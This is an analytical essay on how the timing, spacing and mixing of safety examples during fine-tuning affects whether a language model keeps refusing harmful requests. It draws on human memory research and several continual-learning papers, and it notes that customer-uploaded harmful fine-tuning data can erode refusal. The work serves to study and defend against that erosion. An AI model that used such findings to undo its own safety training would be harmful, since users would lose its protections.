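One explanation for the spacing effect is that people pay less attention to something they have just seen. In support of this, Hintzman and colleagues found in 1973 that when a repeat follows quickly, people retain less from the repeat, not from the first showing. But if people were merely not trying, rewards for remembering should shrink the spacing effect, and they don't. Cepeda and colleagues raise a more general objection. If a repeat affected only a memory's strength and not its rate of decay, the gap that produced the strongest memory would be best however late the test came. But in people, the best gap changes with the delay before the test.

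Gradient training has a close counterpart to reduced attention, since a model learns little from rehearsal while its error is small. In the toy model from the previous section, each safety update removes 20% of the error on the harmful prompt. If the error is 0.24, the first update removes 0.048 and an immediate second one removes 0.038, which is a reason not to repeat one safety example many times in a row. But the objection about decay applies here too. The larger update after a gap doesn't explain why the best gap should depend on when the test is, or why later forgetting should slow down.

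Another explanation is that people store some of their surroundings and state of mind along with what they study, and recall it better when the context at the test is similar. Context drifts over time, so two sessions far apart cover a wider range of contexts, and one of them is more likely to match the test. In simulations based on this idea alone, the best gap grew with the retention interval but became a smaller fraction of it. The idea also predicts that people should be more likely to remember at least one of two different words if they study the words far apart, but Ross and Landauer found in 1978 that they are not. Deliberately varying how people study an item also often fails to help them remember it.

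A network's weights change during training, much as a person's surroundings change between study sessions, and each rehearsal computes its gradient at the current weights. Spreading rehearsals over a run might therefore teach the model to refuse in a way that works across a range of weights and is more likely to survive a customer's fine-tuning. This hypothesis is reasonable, but gradient descent doesn't guarantee it. The last rehearsals still take place at the weights closest to the final ones, and an early rehearsal helps only if later updates leave some trace of it. Varying the wording of safety examples, which is separate from their timing, might also broaden what the model learns.

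According to the remaining explanation, the repeat reminds people of the first occurrence, and recalling it strengthens the memory. Recall takes more effort after a longer gap and strengthens the memory more, unless the gap is so long that the person can't recall the first occurrence. Thios and D'Agostino found in 1976 that longer gaps helped only when the task required people to retrieve the earlier presentation.

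Supervised fine-tuning has no such retrieval step. The software supplies the correct answer and computes an update whether or not the model would have produced it. A person who can't recall the first occurrence gains less from the repeat, but a model that has forgotten its refusal has a large loss and usually gets a large update. Reinforcement learning is more like human retrieval because the model has to generate an answer before training can reward it, so training has no refusal to reward if the model no longer refuses the prompt in any of its attempts.

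### A memory with one number

A simple model of training shows what happens when none of these mechanisms changes the rate of forgetting. Let *w* be 1 when the model is safe and 0 when it fits the task. Each task update multiplies *w* by 0.95. Each safety update moves *w* 20% of the way to 1, so it becomes 0.8*w* + 0.2. The run starts at *w* = 1 and contains 90 task updates and 10 safety updates. In the evenly spaced version, one safety update follows every nine task updates.

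| Order of updates | *w* at the end | *w* after 20 more task updates |
|---|---|---|
| Safety first | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Evenly spaced | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Safety last | 0.89 | 0.32 |

Further task training multiplies all three values by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. Moving a safety update later always helps in this model, because a task update followed by a safety update turns *w* into 0.76*w* + 0.2, while the opposite order gives 0.76*w* + 0.19.

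The table shows an effect of recency, since the three schedules end with different retention intervals. To test spacing itself, we can measure the delay from the last rehearsal, as the human experiments do. Starting from *w* = 0, two safety updates raise *w* to 0.36 with no gap between them, to 0.30 with 10 task updates between them, and to 0.21 with 50. The second safety update corrects more after a longer gap, but it restores only a fifth of what the gap removed. Because *w* then fades at the same rate in every case, no gap is best for every delay. This memory therefore has no spacing effect, as we would expect from the argument about strength and decay.

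This model also can't be both safe and good at the task, because *w* measures the task error too. A task loss of *w*² would be 0.0001 with safety first, 0.16 with even spacing and 0.80 with safety last. Putting safety last preserves refusal best, but it nearly undoes the task training. The toy model with two weights did not have this problem, since the weights (0, 1) give the right score for both of its prompts, and a language model has far more room for such solutions. Still, an experiment on timing should report task performance alongside refusal, since a schedule could look safer only because the model learned less of the task.

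### Adding a slow variable

Animals learn through processes that run on several time scales. *The right time to learn*, a 2016 review of the biology of spacing, describes a family of enzymes called MAPK whose activation appears to contribute to the spacing effect in sea slugs, fruit flies and mammals. In one study of fruit flies, distinct waves of MAPK activity appeared only after spaced trials. A process that outlasts a single lesson might let early rehearsals have a lasting effect.

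To imitate this, let a second number *s* also start at 1 and move either 2% or 0.2% of the way toward *w* after every update. The strength of refusal is now the average of *w* and *s*. The table shows that average for both rates under the same three schedules.

| Speed of *s* | When tested | Safety first | Evenly spaced | Safety last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | end of run | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
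| 2% | 20 task updates later | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 2% | 100 task updates later | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.2% | end of run | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 0.2% | 20 task updates later | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 0.2% | 100 task updates later | 0.355 | 0.373 | 0.370 |

At 2%, rehearsing safety last still works best at every delay. At 0.2%, evenly spaced rehearsal becomes better after about 79 more task updates, but only very slightly.

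The reversal comes from diminishing returns. A safety update leaves *w* higher than a task update would by 0.2 − 0.15*w*, which falls from 0.2 when *w* is 0 to 0.05 when *w* is 1. The slow variable, *s*, eventually absorbs a fixed share of that difference. Spaced safety updates arrive after *w* has fallen, so each adds more to *s*, while massed ones soon raise *w* to a level where another update adds little. Spacing helps only if *s* fades slowly enough to keep the early rehearsals' contribution until the test, and a fade rate of 2% is too fast for that.

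The human design gives a similar result. Both numbers start at 0 and receive two safety updates. When *s* moves 2% each time, back-to-back rehearsal is always best. When it moves 0.2%, back-to-back rehearsal is best if the test comes within about 100 task updates of the second rehearsal. For later tests, the best gap grows with the delay, as in people, but it never exceeds about 27 task updates, and even then it beats back-to-back rehearsal by only about 3%.

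A slow variable can therefore produce a spacing effect, but doesn't always, and in these calculations the benefit is small. When *s* moves only 0.2% per update, the model also learns the task poorly, because half of its behavior has barely changed by the end of the run.

Ordinary fine-tuning has no separate slow weights, but some developers keep a running average of the weights during training and release that average, which is like releasing *s* alone. At 2%, the final value of *s* is 0.26 with safety first, 0.45 with even spacing and 0.33 with safety last. Even spacing gives the highest value because the average reflects most of the run, and late safety updates have little time to affect it. In the one-number model, later fine-tuning by a customer shrinks all three values equally, so even spacing stays ahead. Saving all the safety examples for the end is therefore risky for developers who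 average weights.

### Tests on artificial systems

Some reports of spacing effects in artificial systems actually describe a different effect. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) stored three copies of each of 100 facts as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and added noise that grew with each copy's age. On simulated day 30, they searched for the facts among 25,000 unrelated sentences. The system retrieved 99% of the facts when the repetitions were spread over two weeks, 38% when they were spread over two days, 29% over two hours and 23% within two minutes.

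That is the same order as in people, but the researchers attribute this to the age of the newest copy, which was about 14 days for the widely spaced facts and 30 days for the massed ones. Human experiments usually avoid this problem by measuring the delay from the last study session. The system also did not learn through gradient updates, so the result doesn't show how one round of training interferes with another. The result is closer to the recency effect in the one-number model.

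*Spacing effect improves generalization in biological and artificial systems* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Tsinghua University, reports that spacing improves performance on new cases. The researchers trained image classifiers continuously and spaced changes to the training process rather than repetitions of examples. In one experiment, they varied how often they changed the rate of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. In others, they varied how often the software updated a running average of the weights, or a teacher model whose outputs the classifier learned to imitate. Accuracy was best at intermediate intervals, and regular intervals beat irregular ones with the same average frequency.

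The same paper includes an experiment that did space repetitions, in which fruit flies received five training sessions pairing an odor with electric shocks, between 45 seconds and an hour apart. As in people, the benefit of spacing appeared only on a later test. The spacing made no difference three minutes after training, but after 24 hours, flies trained at 15-minute intervals remembered significantly better than those trained at 45-second intervals and were also better at avoiding a similar odor.

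The classifier results might still be indirectly relevant to rehearsal. *Right Time to Learn* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gains from spacing a teacher's updates to flat minima, regions where the loss stays low even if the weights shift a little. A refusal learned in such a region should better withstand small weight changes from later task training. But neither Tsinghua paper tests whether spacing out safety examples leads a model to a flat minimum.

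*Do Your Best and Get Enough Rest for Continual Learning* (Kang, Seifer and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of gaps between repeats. They trained image classifiers on one group of categories after another, replaying some stored images from earlier groups. Normally each image returns once per epoch. They instead put several altered views of an image into the same batch and reduced the number of epochs to match. The classifier saw the same total number of images, but each one returned after an interval two to five times as long. The table gives final accuracy for two replay methods on a standard set of small photographs, averaged over tests in which the classifier was given each image's group and tests in which it was not.

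| Interval between repeats | iCaRL | DER++ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 2 times as long | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| 3 times as long | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| 4 times as long | 81.3% | 77.8% |
| 5 times as long | 80.1% | 78.9% |

The rise and fall resemble the human pattern, but the results for DER++ are uneven, and the averages cover only three runs. Part of the gain also came from an added loss term that trained the classifier to give similar outputs for different views of the same image. Without that term and the accompanying stronger image alterations, the gain was about 2.5 points for each method, compared with more than 4 in the full version. Even those 2.5 points might not come from the longer interval. The technique shows several versions of an image together and then waits longer before showing it again, and this grouping also changes what each batch contains.

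When Kang and colleagues applied the full method only to the stored images, the counterpart of safety examples, accuracy still rose by more than 2 points with either replay method. This is the best available hint that the gap between rehearsals can matter in a network. However, the result comes from image classifiers trained for 50 epochs on this dataset, so tripling the interval still left about 17 visits to each image. In a three-epoch fine-tuning run, the same change would put all three presentations of a safety example into a single batch, with no later rehearsal.

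## Should the gaps between rehearsals grow?

The gaps between rehearsals can grow instead of staying equal. Flashcard programs bring a new card back soon, then wait longer before each later review. Some recent methods for fine-tuning language models use the same idea, although psychologists disagree about whether it helps people.

### The dispute about people

In 1978 Landauer and Bjork proposed that people remember best if they first recall an item almost immediately and then again after longer and longer gaps. The early test comes before the person has forgotten the item, and the later tests should strengthen the memory by making recall gradually harder. Some later experiments favored growing gaps, some favored equal gaps, and many found no difference. *Is expanding retrieval a superior method for learning text materials?* (Karpicke and Roediger, 2010) describes belief in growing gaps as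 widespread but the evidence for them as scarce.

Many of these experiments were flawed because the growing-gap group got more successful practice. People who take their first test after one intervening trial might recall 80% of the items, compared with 60% for people who wait five trials. Without feedback, people can't relearn the items they missed. Karpicke and Bauernschmidt (2011), in *Spaced Retrieval*, dealt with this by having 96 students recall each of 24 Swahili words once before its schedule began. The students were then tested on each word three more times. The table gives the number of trials before each of these three tests and the share of words recalled a week later, averaged over the three patterns.

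| Total spacing | Growing | Equal | Shrinking | Recall after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trials | 1, 5, 9 | 5, 5, 5 | 9, 5, 1 | 49% |
| 30 trials | 5, 10, 15 | 10, 10, 10 | 15, 10, 5 | 64% |
| 90 trials | 15, 30, 45 | 30, 30, 30 | 45, 30, 15 | 75% |

Total spacing had a large effect, but the pattern of gaps had no detectable effect at any total. Three tests in a row led to 26% recall, about the same as the 25% after a single successful recall. Judging by response times, growing gaps made recall harder from test to test when the total was 15 or 30 trials, as Landauer and Bjork expected, but memory a week later was no better.

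Latimier, Peyre and Ramus (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Benefit of Spacing out Retrieval Practice Episodes*, combined 29 studies and found that spaced tests beat massed tests by 0.74 standard deviations. Growing gaps beat equal gaps by only 0.034, which was not statistically significant. Growing gaps did relatively better in studies that tested each item more often, so they may still help in schedules with many tests.

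Landauer and Bjork's argument for growing gaps depends on recall, which plays no part in supervised fine-tuning. If growing gaps help networks, it must be for another reason.

### How FOREVER decides when to rehearse

*FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model should rehearse most often when it is forgetting fastest. The researchers measured the loss on earlier tasks while Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, learned new ones. The loss rose by 0.0023 per update over the first 60 updates, but by 0.0003 per update between updates 240 and 300. About 70% of the total rise came in the first 120 updates.

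Their method, FOREVER, therefore rehearses often at the start of each new task and less often later. It also measures time by how far the weights have moved, since the same number of updates can change a model a lot or very little. It works as follows:

1. After each update on the new task, the program computes the size of the change, Δₜ = ‖θₜ − θₜ₋₁‖, where θ stands for the trainable weights. This is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the individual weights.
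2. It adds up the sizes since the start of the task: τₜ = Δ₁ + … + Δₜ.
3. The total after the first 24 updates becomes one "day".
4. When the total reaches 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 days, and so on, the model stops training on the new task and trains for two epochs on stored examples from earlier tasks.
5. At the end of the task, the model trains on the stored examples for one more short epoch. The clock restarts with the next task.

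Suppose a model has two weights, and an update changes one by 0.006 and the other by 0.008. The size of that update is √(0.006² + 0.008²) = 0.01. If the first 24 updates are all this size, a day is 24 × 0.01 = 0.24. The table shows what happens if later updates are smaller.

| Updates | Size of each update | Total at the end | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–24 | 0.010 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 25–72 | 0.005 | 0.48 | 2 |
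| 73–312 | 0.002 | 0.96 | 4 |

When updates get smaller, FOREVER's clock makes the gaps between replays grow even faster. The first three replays come after updates 24, 72 and 312. If every 24 updates counted as a day, they would come after updates 24, 48 and 96.

This resembles the earlier hypothesis that rehearsal should depend on the amount of interfering change, but the clock measures the size of a change, not its direction. An update that strengthens refusal moves the clock forward as much as an equally large one that weakens it. A weight that changes and then returns to its original value adds to the total both times. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that update size is only an indirect measure of forgetting. The dot product of the task and safety gradients would be more direct, but it requires computing an extra gradient on safety examples.

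The clock also depends heavily on the first 24 updates. Suppose a run has 938 task updates, a 3% warmup and cosine decay, and update size is proportional to the learning rate. The learning rate is still climbing during the first 24 updates, so the first day is unusually short. Replays on days 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 would come at about updates 24, 35, 57, 89, 178 and 373. The model would then train for another 565 updates before the final replay. A developer using this clock would do better to measure the length of a day after the warmup ends.

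### Growing, equal and shrinking gaps

Feng and colleagues compared schedules by training Qwen3-0.6B on 15 language tasks in a single order. The tasks included summarization, question answering and sentiment analysis, but none measured safety. Each task had 1,000 training examples, and the program stored 20 of them for later replay. The researchers report that every schedule had the same replay budget.

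In the table, the overall score is the average over all 15 tasks at the end of the sequence. The change on old tasks is the average difference between a task's score right after the model learned it and its final score. The last column, the average score right after learning, can be calculated from the other two.

| Gaps | Replay days | Overall score | Change on old tasks | Score right after learning |
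|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing (standard) | 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 … | 42.5 | −2.8 | 45.1 |
| Growing (doubling) | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 … | 42.3 | −2.6 | 44.7 |
| Growing (squares) | 1, 4, 9, 16 … | 41.5 | −3.2 | 44.5 |
| Equal | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 … | 40.9 | −3.6 | 44.3 |
| Shrinking | 15, 7, 4, 2, 1 | 37.2 | −7.8 | 44.5 |

All three growing schedules beat equal gaps. However, only about half of the standard schedule's 1.6-point advantage comes from forgetting less. The rest comes from learning the tasks better in the first place.

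In a separate ablation (an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method), replaying only at the end of each task led to an overall score of 40.9 and a change of −6.9 on old tasks. This implies a score of 47.3 right after learning, the highest of any version. Without interruptions, the model learned new tasks better but then forgot more of them. Using the standard replay days with a clock that counted updates led to 41.3 and −3.9, so FOREVER's own clock was better by 1.2 points.

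These differences are small compared with FOREVER's total advantage over ordinary replay. Averaged over two task orders, FOREVER scored 42.1 and a basic method with fixed replay intervals scored 34.7. Most of that 7.4-point difference probably comes from other parts of the method.

The length of the day mattered almost as much as the pattern. With a day defined by the first 96 updates instead of 24, the standard growing schedule scored 41.2, with a change of −4.4 on old tasks. That is only slightly better overall than equal gaps with the shorter day, and the forgetting is worse. Longer days also mean fewer replays in a task of fixed length, so this result doesn't separate the effect of spacing from the effect of the number of replays.

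The scores are averages of three runs, and the paper does not report how much the runs varied. The ablation also includes a "fixed-interval" version that scored 40.1, with −5.2 on old tasks, somewhat worse than the equal gaps in the table. It is unclear what schedule that version used, because the paper lists its replay times as updates 24, 48, 96 and so on, with gaps that double.

### Did the shrinking gaps really shrink?

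The poor result for shrinking gaps may come from how the program reads the list of days. According to the published algorithm, the program checks one threshold at a time, replays when the clock has reached it, and then moves to the next. With the list 15, 7, 4, 2, 1, the first replay comes on day 15. Days 7, 4, 2 and 1 have already passed by then, so the program replays after each of the next four task updates.

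If the descending list of days is read literally, the shrinking schedule has a long stretch without rehearsal, followed by five replays almost in a row. If a task ends before day 15, the only replay is the one at the end. The program may have handled the list differently. The instructions in WoodScene's *FOREVER* repository, which contains the code, describe a setting for the length of a day but not how the program treats a descending list.

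A schedule with truly shrinking gaps would reverse the standard gaps of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 days, so it would replay on days 8, 11, 13, 14 and 15. Until someone tests that schedule, we can conclude little about shrinking gaps from the score of 37.2. The score is also puzzling because, on the literal reading, the tested schedule includes at least as many replays as replaying only at the end, yet it scored 3.7 points lower. Training repeatedly on the same few stored examples may have done harm, or the code may not match the published algorithm.

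### Different start and end times

The growing and equal schedules also start and stop at different times. Going by the listed days, the standard growing schedule starts on day 1 and reaches day 15 by its fifth replay, while the equal schedule starts on day 2 and reaches only day 10. Growing gaps may have done better because the first replay was earlier or because a later one was closer to the end of the task. The second explanation is less likely if every version kept the final replay after each task, because all of them then had the same retention interval.

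Frequent early rehearsal may not be what helps. The schedule based on squares scored 0.6 points higher than the equal schedule, even though it replays only twice in the first eight days and the equal schedule replays four times. The difference is small enough that it could be chance, but it suggests that a replay on day 1 or the later replays may matter more than the number of early ones.

### The learning rate and the weight penalty

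Growing gaps put more rehearsal early, when the learning rate is usually highest, so they might work better because the rehearsal is stronger rather than because it is better timed. Feng and colleagues give a learning rate of 0.0003 but don't say how it changes during a task. They report that the day-7 replay came between about updates 140 and 180, depending on the task. If every update were as large as the average of the first 24, that replay would have come at update 168. So up to day 7, updates were on average between 8% smaller and 24% larger than the first 24. Any large effect of shrinking updates in these runs must come from later replays.

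In a run with a steep decay, the effect could be larger, but it would not always favor early rehearsal. The one-number memory described earlier, in which *w* measures how safe the model is, can illustrate this with a run that starts at *w* = 1 and includes a single safety update. Both task and safety updates shrink in proportion to a learning rate that falls linearly to zero. If task training does little damage overall, the safety update helps most about 42% of the way through, because an earlier update has too little damage to repair and a later one comes when the learning rate is too low. If task updates do more damage, the best time is later, because the task training that follows the safety update also undoes more of the repair. With a 5% loss per task update at the peak learning rate and 938 updates, the best time is about 85% of the way through. A falling learning rate is therefore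 a reason not to leave all rehearsal to the very end, but it does not explain why replay on days 1 and 2 should help.

FOREVER also does more at each replay than train on old examples. The replay loss has a second term:

L_replay = L_old + β Σⱼ(θⱼ − θⱼ*)²

L_old is the ordinary loss on the stored examples, and θ* is a copy of the weights from the end of the previous task. The second term penalizes distance from that copy, which pulls the weights back toward it at each replay. The penalty's strength, β, rises when recent updates are larger than those at the start of the new task and falls when they are smaller.

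Changing the schedule therefore also changes when this pull occurs and how strong it is. Removing the penalty while keeping the growing gaps lowered the overall score by 2.6 points to 39.9, with a change of −4.4 on old tasks. That drop is larger than the 1.6-point difference between growing and equal gaps. Feng and colleagues report no equal-gap run without the penalty, so their results can't show whether growing gaps help in ordinary rehearsal.

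### Growing gaps without the penalty

Lu, He and colleagues (2026) tested growing gaps without a weight penalty in *MSSR*. They fine-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on sequences of general, reading and mathematics tasks, again with no measure of safety. In one comparison, average accuracy was 76.1% with a constant gap of 3, 77.8% with gaps of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, and 78.5% with gaps of 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and so on.

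These numbers are the gaps between replays, whereas in FOREVER the same numbers are the days on which replay happens. Over 29 units, the best schedule would replay five times and the constant one nine times. If each replay were the same size, growing gaps would have achieved more with less rehearsal. But MSSR also shrinks the share of old examples in each replay as training goes on, so the gaps were probably not the only difference.

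The paper also reports forgetting of 4.8, 3.1 and 2.4 points for the three schedules. These figures add no independent support, because accuracy and forgetting sum to 80.9 for every schedule. Another table in the paper compares nearly the same schedules and gives accuracies of 84.6%, 87.2% and 89.1%. The schedules rank in the same order, but the paper does not explain why these accuracies are so much higher.

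Lu, He and colleagues also tested their scheduler alone, without the part of MSSR that chooses which examples to replay. On a sequence of three tasks, it beat fixed replay by an average of 0.4 points with Mistral-7B, 0.2 with Llama-3.1-8B and about 1.3 with Qwen2.5-7B. On a sequence of 11 tasks, it did better than fixed replay on nine with Qwen and seven with Llama. The largest gain was on multiple-choice science questions, where accuracy rose by 10 points with Qwen and 11 with Llama. Growing gaps may therefore help without a weight penalty, but the average benefit is small and may depend on the task.

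Growing gaps can also save computing time. In *Task-Focused Consolidation with Spaced Recall*, Bamnodkar (2025) trained an image classifier and lengthened the gap between rehearsals by half each time it passed a memory test. This version used 77% fewer replay batches than one that replayed throughout, but its accuracy was 10.2% instead of 13.2%. Each figure comes from one run, and no version with equal gaps used as few replay batches, so the experiment does not show whether growing the gaps helped.

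### Predictions for safety examples

The hypothesis for fine-tuning is that growing gaps preserve refusal better than equal gaps when both schedules have the same rehearsal budget, last rehearsal and learning rate at each rehearsal. Refusal does erode fastest at the start, and FOREVER's first replay, after update 24, would come just after the steepest damage Cao and colleagues measured.

But later rehearsal can often repair early damage, so the hypothesis also requires early rehearsal to have a lasting effect. One possibility is that early rehearsal steers the model toward a way of doing the new task that leaves refusal intact, before it learns one that doesn't. FOREVER reports better initial learning with growing gaps, which is compatible with this idea, but nobody has tested the idea on refusal.

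FOREVER provides some evidence against the rival prediction that only the total amount of rehearsal and the time since the last rehearsal matter. The growing and equal schedules reportedly had the same budget, and the algorithm ends every task with a replay, yet their scores differed. The amount of rehearsal also had little effect within the range the researchers tried. Raising the number of epochs per replay from one to four changed the overall score only from 42.2 to 42.6. But the penalty and the different start times could explain the difference between schedules, and the human experiments give little reason to expect the pattern alone to have an effect.

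Comparing the two six-block schedules in the running example would distinguish between these predictions. With a constant learning rate, the one-number memory reaches 0.97 under either schedule, because the last block repairs almost all the damage regardless of what came before. It also predicts no difference between the schedules after a customer fine-tunes the model further. A clear, repeatable difference in attack success would count against that prediction.

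With the usual cosine decay of the learning rate, the last block would have almost no effect, so the fifth would become the last useful one. If the gaps grow, the fifth block comes at about half the peak learning rate and is followed by 484 task updates, whereas with equal gaps it comes at about a tenth of the peak and is followed by 188. Either schedule could therefore perform better for reasons unrelated to whether the gaps grow.

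The test would be more informative with a third schedule that reverses the growing gaps (484, 242, 121, 61 and 30 task updates). If frequent early rehearsal protects refusal, this schedule should do worst of the three. The rival prediction is that all three will do equally well.

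## Mixing safety examples in or giving them in blocks

Spacing means leaving time between repetitions of the same material, and interleaving means practicing other material in between. A student who does ten fraction problems, rests for an hour and does ten more has spaced the practice but not interleaved it. A student who alternates between fractions and percentages has interleaved them, and one who finishes all the fractions before starting the percentages has blocked them. Pausing a network's training leaves its weights unchanged, so the gap between rehearsals always contains other training.

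A developer has two separate choices about mixing. The first is whether to mix refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to harmless requests that resemble them, or to keep the two apart. The second is whether to spread the safety examples through the task data or group them into blocks. Research on how people learn categories is mostly relevant to the first choice, and most experiments on neural networks concern the second.

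### Telling similar categories apart

In *Learning Concepts and Categories*, Kornell and Bjork (2008) showed 120 students six landscapes or skyscapes by each of 12 artists. Each painting appeared for three seconds with the artist's name below it. For half the artists, the six paintings came consecutively, and for the other half, they were mixed with other artists' work. The students then had to say who had painted a series of new pictures. At the start of the test, they named 61% of the artists correctly after mixed study and 35% after blocked study. Kornell and Bjork had expected blocks to work better, because they thought an artist's style would be easier to notice across several paintings in a row.

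Studying in blocks might only have made the artists' names harder to recall, so in a second experiment 80 students just judged whether each new painting was by an artist they had studied. They recognized 77% of the paintings by artists whose work they had studied mixed with others' and 67% of those by artists they had studied in blocks, with similar rates of false recognition.

Most students didn't notice that mixing helped them. In the first experiment, 78% did better with mixing, but 78% said blocks worked at least as well. A developer could make a similar mistake by judging by the training loss, which falls quickly during a block of refusals even if the model is only learning to refuse everything.

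Mixing also spaces out each artist's paintings, and Kornell and Bjork could not separate the effect of mixing from that of spacing. *Similarity matters* (Brunmair and Richter, 2019) describes later experiments that added time between items. The added time tended to hurt interleaved learning, but it made no difference or helped in blocked learning. This suggests that people benefit from seeing different categories close together, not only from spacing.

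Brunmair and Richter combined 59 studies and found that interleaving had an average advantage over blocking of 0.42 standard deviations. The advantage was 0.67 for paintings and 0.34 for mathematics, with no reliable effect for explanatory texts. For words, blocking had the advantage, by 0.39. In one of the word studies, people had to work out concepts such as "lives underground" from lists of examples, and in another they had to learn French pronunciation rules.

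A likely explanation is that people compare each item with the one before it, so interleaving draws attention to differences between categories, while blocking draws attention to what members of one category share. Consistent with this, interleaving helped more when the categories were similar. But it also helped more when members of a category differed from one another, the opposite of what Brunmair and Richter predicted in their introduction.

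Kornell and Bjork designed a task to favor blocks. Students had to find the one word that completes six phrases, such as "fire" for "___ cracker" and "___ truck", and remember it later. They recalled 34% of the words when the six phrases came together. Mixing in phrases from other sets made the puzzles nearly impossible to solve, and recall fell to 22%.

### Harmful requests and harmless look-alikes

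"How can I kill a Python process?" resembles a request for help with murder, but a model should answer it. Harmful requests also vary widely, from credit card fraud to weapons. Interleaving helped people most with categories like these, which are similar to each other but varied within. This suggests that mixing harmful requests with harmless look-alikes would reduce over-refusal more than presenting the two in separate blocks.

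Gradient training can give a network a benefit similar to the one a person might get from comparing each example with the previous one, though the network doesn't make that comparison. In the two-weight toy model, the first input stands for the word "kill" and the second for a human victim. The harmful prompt contains both and should score 1, and the look-alike contains only the first and should score 0. The table shows the scores after 30 updates on each prompt, starting from weights of zero with a learning rate of 0.1.

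| Order of updates | Harmful prompt | Look-alike | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 refusals, then 30 helpful answers | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 30 helpful answers, then 30 refusals | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 refusals, then 10 helpful answers, three times | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| One refusal, then one helpful answer, 30 times | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.79 |

A refusal update raises the weight on the word "kill" and the weight on the threat to a person equally, because the harmful prompt contains both. The model therefore learns to refuse the word as much as the threat. A helpful answer lowers only the weight on "kill". If more refusal examples follow, they make up for that drop by raising both weights again, and the weight on the threat ends up higher than before. That weight is all that separates the two prompts, so the model learns the distinction only if training returns to refusals after the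 helpful answers.

Short blocks do almost as well as strict alternation in this example, which suggests that the two kinds of prompt don't have to share a batch. With ordinary shuffling in the running example, only about 23% of batches contain both a refusal and a helpful answer to a look-alike, but the two kinds are seldom more than a few updates apart, so shuffling should already provide most of the benefit. The risky schedules are those that put all the refusals first and try to correct over-refusal afterward, or the reverse.

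The results for words raise some doubt about mixing, since blocks helped people find a feature that unlike examples had in common. A model with no concept of harm might need to discover one from its refusals. But Cao and colleagues found that their models still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones internally after refusal had weakened, so rehearsal probably has to reconnect that distinction to the right response. A chat model that already separates the two would also gain less from mixing than the toy model, which starts with no knowledge.

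To test the hypothesis, an experimenter could mix the 350 refusals and 150 helpful answers in one run and separate them into blocks in two others, with refusals first in one and last in the other. Both block orders are necessary because, as the table shows, whichever kind comes last has an advantage. The experimenter would also need to compare both error rates. Zbib and colleagues prepared files in nearly these orders, but their software reshuffled the examples.

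### Why networks need mixing more than people do

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly's theory of complementary learning systems explains why a brain can cope with blocked lessons better than a network can. They taught a network facts about various living things and then introduced the penguin, a bird that swims but can't fly. The network learned quickly when they trained it on the penguin alone, but it forgot much of what it had learned about other animals. When they mixed the penguin with the old examples, it learned more slowly and forgot little.

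According to their theory, the neocortex has the same weakness because it stores many memories in the same connections. The hippocampus avoids the problem by storing each new experience in a pattern that overlaps little with others. Because the brain later replays new experiences among other memories, a person can study in blocks and still get some mixing. In fine-tuning, the developer has to do the mixing by adding old examples to the training data.

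People can learn better from blocked practice than from mixed practice. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues, 2018), people learned, by trial and error, two unrelated rules for sorting pictures of trees. Those who practiced one rule at a time for long stretches did better on a later test that mixed the rules than those who had practiced them mixed. Standard deep networks forgot the first rule when trained on the same tasks in blocks.

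*Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* reports a similar contrast with stories. Participants read 200 short stories and predicted what would happen next. The café the character entered determined how the story unfolded, but nobody told the participants this. They learned better when the stories came in blocks than when they were mixed. In simulations, models that did not keep the two kinds of story separate learned nearly perfectly from mixed stories but suffered interference from blocks.

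One proposed reason people learn worse when tasks are mixed is that they are slow to switch between them. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* reproduces this effect with a "sluggish" task signal, which carries traces of the previous trial's task into the current one. Constant switching then blurs the two rules. A language model computes its answer to each training example separately, so it has no comparable carryover between prompts.

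These findings don't contradict the painting experiments, because the tasks were different. The painting learners answered the same question about every picture, while the tree learners had to switch between two rules. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a related pattern in which people do better with blocks when a task follows a short rule and better with mixing when it doesn't. When people learn two whole tasks, however, similarity can make mixing less effective. *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference* (Menghi, Vigano’ et al., 2025) found that mixing two tasks hurt performance when the tasks had a similar structure, compared with when they had different structures.

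Distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar is like the painting task, since the model has to decide in each case whether to comply. Learning a customer's task while continuing to refuse harmful requests is more like learning two tree rules, which people need in blocks and networks need mixed. The human result is therefore a poor guide to how a developer should combine safety and task data.

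People and networks differ partly in degree. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, taught people and simple networks where imaginary plants grew in summer and winter. Each plant's winter position was a fixed angle around a circle from its summer position, such as 120 degrees. Learners then studied new plants with a different angle before returning to the original ones. Both people and networks were more likely to apply the new angle to the old plants when it differed from the original by 30 degrees than when it differed by 180. When the difference was 30 degrees, the networks lost the original angle completely, while some people kept the two angles separate. All the learners studied the two sets of plants in sequence, so the experiment can't show whether mixing them would have helped.

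### Alternating between safety and task training

In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested blocks of safety rehearsal in a language model. They worried that customers of companies selling fine-tuning as a service may upload harmful examples. They first trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 others. Of those 5,000, 90% asked the model to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, and 10% contained harmful answers.

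Their basic method alternates between 100 updates on safety examples and 900 on the customer's data. The full method, Lisa, adds a penalty to the loss in each stretch:

L = L_data + (ρ/2)‖w − w_switch‖²

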